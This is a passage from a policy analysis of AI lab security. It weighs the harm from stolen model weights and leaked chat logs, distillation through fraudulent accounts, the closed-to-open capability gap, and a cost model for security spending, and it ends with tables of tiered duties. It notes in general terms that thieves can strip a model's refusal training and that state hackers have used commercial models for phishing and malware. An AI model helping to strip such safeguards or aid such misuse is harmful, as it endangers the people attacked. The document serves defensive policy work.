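If three in four cases become known, the 2023 intrusion, Ding's theft and the recordings at OpenAI imply a true total of four. If only one in ten becomes known, they imply a total of 30. Nobody knows the share, and it surely varies with the attacker. A researcher who wants a reward reports the break-in, while a foreign intelligence service tries to stay hidden. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent friendly intruders and careless thieves.

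None of the five cases is known to have involved the theft of model weights, which may be somewhat easier to notice because the files are large. But a lab that doesn't monitor its outgoing data could still miss it, and Google overlooked Ding's uploads for a long time even though it had a record of them.

Failed attempts are almost as hard to count. In a rare public example, Cathedral spent days on Anthropic's own software and made no progress against it, which suggests that those defences had some value. OpenAI says it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, but outsiders can't tell from that how many attempts it stops. One successful intrusion in ten attempts would indicate poor security, while one in 10,000 might be very good. Without the number of attempts, outsiders can learn from the record which weaknesses intruders have used, but not how often a lab's defences hold.

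## How large the harm would be, and how far duties should rise with it

How strict the rules should be depends on how much harm each theft does, as well as on how many break-ins there are. The five views differ most about the harm. Someone who thinks a stolen model gives the thief a few months' lead over free alternatives will probably want ordinary safeguards, while someone who thinks it could help a state automate research, or a terrorist build a weapon, will want vetting and shielded rooms.

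Past leaks are a poor guide to how much harm a new one would do. By 2024, RAND had counted two, one of a Meta language model and one of a Mistral model that came close to GPT-4. Neither is known to have led to a disaster, but both models were far weaker than today's.

### What a thief gains from the weights

The most immediate gain from stealing a model's weights is the ability to use it without safeguards. A lab that runs a model on its own machines can watch for abuse, ban accounts and tighten its filters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, notes that these measures depend on controlling access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that anyone who has the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI was writing about published weights, but the same is true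 of stolen ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage. The group used Claude to build phishing sites, run commands inside victims' networks and rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and disrupted the operation. If the group had been running a stolen copy of the model, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and no record of the targets. But the group did all this with commercial models, so the safeguards a thief would escape are far from perfect.

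A rival state would mainly save time and computing power by stealing a lab's weights. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. Most of a lab's computing budget goes on experiments. A thief with the finished weights can skip both the experiments and the final training run.

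A thief could also train the stolen model on examples of successful intrusions to make it better at hacking, or use it to generate millions of answers for training smaller models. Customers can do some of this too, but labs hide much of a model's reasoning from them and close accounts that seem to be collecting answers to train other models.

The potential harm depends on what the newest models can do. AISI has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023 and found some of the largest jumps so far in two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cyberattacks. The evidence on biology is less clear. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", but that wording does not specify how much the model helped them.

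### Computing power and the short life of a lead

Stolen weights are useless without machines to run them. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory, slightly less than a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips provides. A criminal gang could rent a few such servers. Running the model is also cheap. In AISI's tests, a full-length attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's Opus models. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

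A state that wanted a stolen model to do the work of large research teams would need thousands of chips running day and night, and US export controls limit how many China can buy. The need for computing power therefore restricts the most ambitious uses of a stolen model much more than criminal ones.

The thief's advantage also shrinks as other models catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That gap is eight points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyberattacks, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index, measured in October 2026.

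The real gaps may be larger than these. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the difference by almost a factor of two. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so they can't show how the models compare against a well-guarded target. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

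The closed models' lead seems to last only months. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that by the end of September Anthropic was warning that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking.

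A simple sum shows how long a stolen model stays better than anything the thief could download. Suppose the thief copies it p months before its release and needs s months to get it running, and an equally good open model appears g months after the release. The advantage W then lasts

W = p + g − s

With p = 3, g = 4 and s = 1, the thief has six months. If a limit on outgoing data made the copying take three months, the thief would have only three. Someone who steals the model four months after its release gains almost nothing, at least in general ability. A lab could therefore reasonably relax its protection of a model once open models match it.

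A few months can still matter a great deal. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get the same capabilities without safeguards. A theft at release would take that time away. Attackers can already move quickly with open models. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

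The gap could also widen. Developers of open models could stop publishing them, as Alibaba has shown some signs of doing, and a stolen model would then keep its value for longer. If AI comes to do most AI research, a thief might use a six-month lead to build a better model and stay ahead. AISI's comparison also did not cover biology, and a short gap in cyber capability does not imply a short one there.

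### Distillation, the route without a theft

A rival can use distillation to gain some of a model's abilities from its answers, without access to its weights. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who distil another lab's models through false accounts, in breach of that lab's terms of service.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. By Anthropic's account, the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the harvesting among other customers' requests. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, because a model learns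 more from the steps than from the result. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that in September Anthropic said it had found campaigns by seven Chinese labs, all aimed at its generally available models rather than Mythos. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had declined in July to confirm that Kimi K3 was distilled.

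Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September claims against it, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which were also accused, didn't respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic has since accused as well. He called the claim against Alibaba an attempt to hold back China's progress.

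Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave a more specific answer in July, after a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. He noted that Fable went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and joked about training a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports AI experts' objection that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers.

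Xian's point makes it unlikely that Moonshot built most of K3 from Fable. It is a weaker answer to Anthropic's February claim that Moonshot used earlier Claude models. Fable had also been available for a few days in June, before the export order. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records, but outsiders can't check those records, and the company has a commercial interest in the dispute. In October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to support this.

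Epoch AI tentatively concludes in its essay that distillation can cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a set of hard science questions and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. Anyone distilling a model also has to do much of the trial-and-error training that makes a model reason well.

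Distillation makes stealing a released model less worthwhile, because a rival can get part of the benefit by paying for access under false names. It doesn't help a rival who wants an unreleased model, so unreleased weights deserve the strongest protection. Better defences against distillation could also make theft more attractive to some rivals. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%.

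### Leaked logs

The harm from leaked chat logs is much easier to predict. In 2020 an extortionist emailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and demanded €200 in bitcoin from each to keep their therapy notes private. The stolen records covered about 33,000 people and included their names, so it was clear how the theft could harm them.

Ordinary criminals already specialise in this kind of theft. Anthropic's threat report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, who typically go straight to a company's databases for customer data. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted the data on a public website to force a ransom. Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its business customers.

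States want private conversations too. The suspected Russian group linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and copied their messages in bulk. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. A frontier lab's chat logs might well interest both kinds of thief.

Sensitive logs can also leak during distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that one request came from a user with likely links to the Chinese army, who asked whether a man tracked by hundreds of street cameras was behaving abnormally. Traffic through DeepSeek included working passwords for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, these users' requests reached a foreign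 company without any break-in.

Zaman and Hoque found high or extreme privacy risks in about 3.6% of conversations. If that share held generally, a leak of ten million conversations would include about 360,000 with such risks. The harm from a leak is roughly limited to the number of people in the logs multiplied by the worst that could happen to each. The harm from stolen weights has no obvious limit, but it could also be close to zero. It fades as better models appear, whereas a leaked message about an abortion or an affair can still hurt someone 20 years later.

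### How much security is worth buying

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published a model for turning an estimate of harm into a limit on what a company should spend to protect information. They assumed that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. Under two common forms of that assumption, the limit is about 37% of the company's expected loss.

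One of these forms shows where the figure comes from. Let E be the expected yearly loss with present safeguards, which is the chance of a breach multiplied by its cost. Suppose that spending a further z dollars reduces this loss to E × e^(−kz), where e is about 2.718 and k measures how well the money works. The company wants the lowest total of spending and remaining loss,

z + E × e^(−kz)

The total is lowest when z = ln(kE) / k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(kE) / (kE), which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when kE equals e. The share is smaller if security spending works much worse than this, because little of it is worth buying, or much better, because a smaller sum is enough.

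The limit holds only if the company cares only about average losses, makes one decision for one period and can buy security in small amounts. A shielded building doesn't fit the last condition, because half of one is worthless. Jan Willemson, a cryptographer, showed in 2006 that other plausible-looking breach functions can justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss, or nearly all of it under slightly looser assumptions. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and treated the threat as fixed, whereas a spy who meets better defences may try harder or turn to another lab.

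The figures in this example are all invented. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance each year of having its weights stolen, which would cost it $5 billion. Its expected loss is $500 million a year. If the total cost to everyone, including the lab, is $50 billion, society's expected loss is $5 billion a year. Suppose also that every $70 million of yearly security spending halves the risk.

| | The lab's own loss | Everyone's loss | Everyone's loss if the harm to others is ten times smaller |
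|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $500 million | $5 billion | $950 million |
| Most it could be worth spending (37%) | $184 million | $1.84 billion | $349 million |
| Best spending if $70 million halves the risk | $162 million | $394 million | $226 million |
| Yearly chance of theft that remains | 2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

A well-run lab that counted only its own loss would spend $162 million on safeguards and accept a 2% chance of theft. Counting the harm to others as well would justify spending $232 million more. This gap is the economic case for regulation, as supporters of government standards argue. A law could close it by requiring the extra safeguards or by making the lab pay for harm to others. Liability would work badly if the harm exceeded the company's assets, or if nobody could prove that a particular attack used the stolen model.

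However, the limits in the table exaggerate the difference between the lab's interest and society's. When the expected loss rises tenfold, so does the limit, but the best spending only slightly more than doubles, because each successive halving removes less risk. The model therefore does not imply that $1.84 billion is the right budget.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the harm estimate. If harm to others is ten times smaller, the lab should spend only $64 million more than it would anyway. If everyone's total loss is ten times smaller, it equals the lab's own loss of $500 million, and the lab should spend no more than it would anyway. A rule requiring it to spend $394 million would then cost an extra $232 million a year to prevent about $91 million of expected harm. Informed people can reasonably disagree about SL4 and SL5 because nobody can currently estimate the harm from stolen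 weights to within a factor of ten.

### Duties by asset and attacker

To compare the views, it helps to group the duties into three levels.

| Level | Documentation | Training | Vetting | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A list of assets, access rights and controls | When people start, on logins and reporting | References | A yearly self-check |
| Full | A written programme with a risk assessment, reviewed yearly | Yearly, plus job-specific instruction and drills | Background checks for people with access | A yearly outside audit that tests the controls |
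| Strict | A plan for every copy and every route of attack | Also rehearsals of bribery and blackmail attempts | Repeated checks and reporting of foreign contacts | Continuous testing and staged thefts |

The next table shows roughly what supporters of each view would ask for, judging from their arguments, if legislators extended data-security law to weights and know-how.

| Asset and attacker | Data-security law | Levels matched to the attacker | Developers' own measures | Government standards | Against strict security |
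|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User logs; criminals, insiders and states | Full, basic vetting | Full | Full, if customers insist | Full, with inspectors | Full, basic vetting |
| Weights of a released frontier model; criminals and insiders | Full, basic vetting | Full, strict audit | Full, basic audit | Full, strict audit | Full, basic vetting |
| Weights of an unreleased model that automates research; states | Full | Strict | Full; strict if rivals do the same | Strict, with government vetting | Full |
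| Know-how; spies and insiders | Full | Full or strict, depending on the attacker | Basic or full | Full | Basic, without compartments |
| Small developer with a model weaker than the open ones; criminals | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| Small developer with a model as dangerous as the leaders'; states | Basic or full, depending on size and risk | Strict | Basic or full | Strict, perhaps in a shared data centre | Basic or full |
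| Published weights; people who tamper with the download | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic |

The views nearly agree on user logs, where the harm is certain and ordinary measures provide most of the protection. They disagree most about unreleased models that could automate research. The harm estimate matters most for these models, which face the strongest attackers and have no open substitute. Someone who accepts the $5 billion figure has good reason to pay for strict duties, but a tenth of that figure would not be enough to justify them.

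A small developer's duties should depend more on what it holds than on its revenue. A ten-person company that adapts an open model for therapy has weights that few people would bother to steal, but a leak of its chat logs could ruin thousands of lives. It should have the full duties for its logs and only the basic ones for its weights. Another ten-person company might hold no chats but train a model that can design pathogens, so it would need the stronger protection for its weights.

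Until the day of release, a developer that publishes its weights has the same duties for them as any other lab with a comparable model. After release, it has only the basic duties, to keep the download free of tampering. Its duties for any user logs stay the same.
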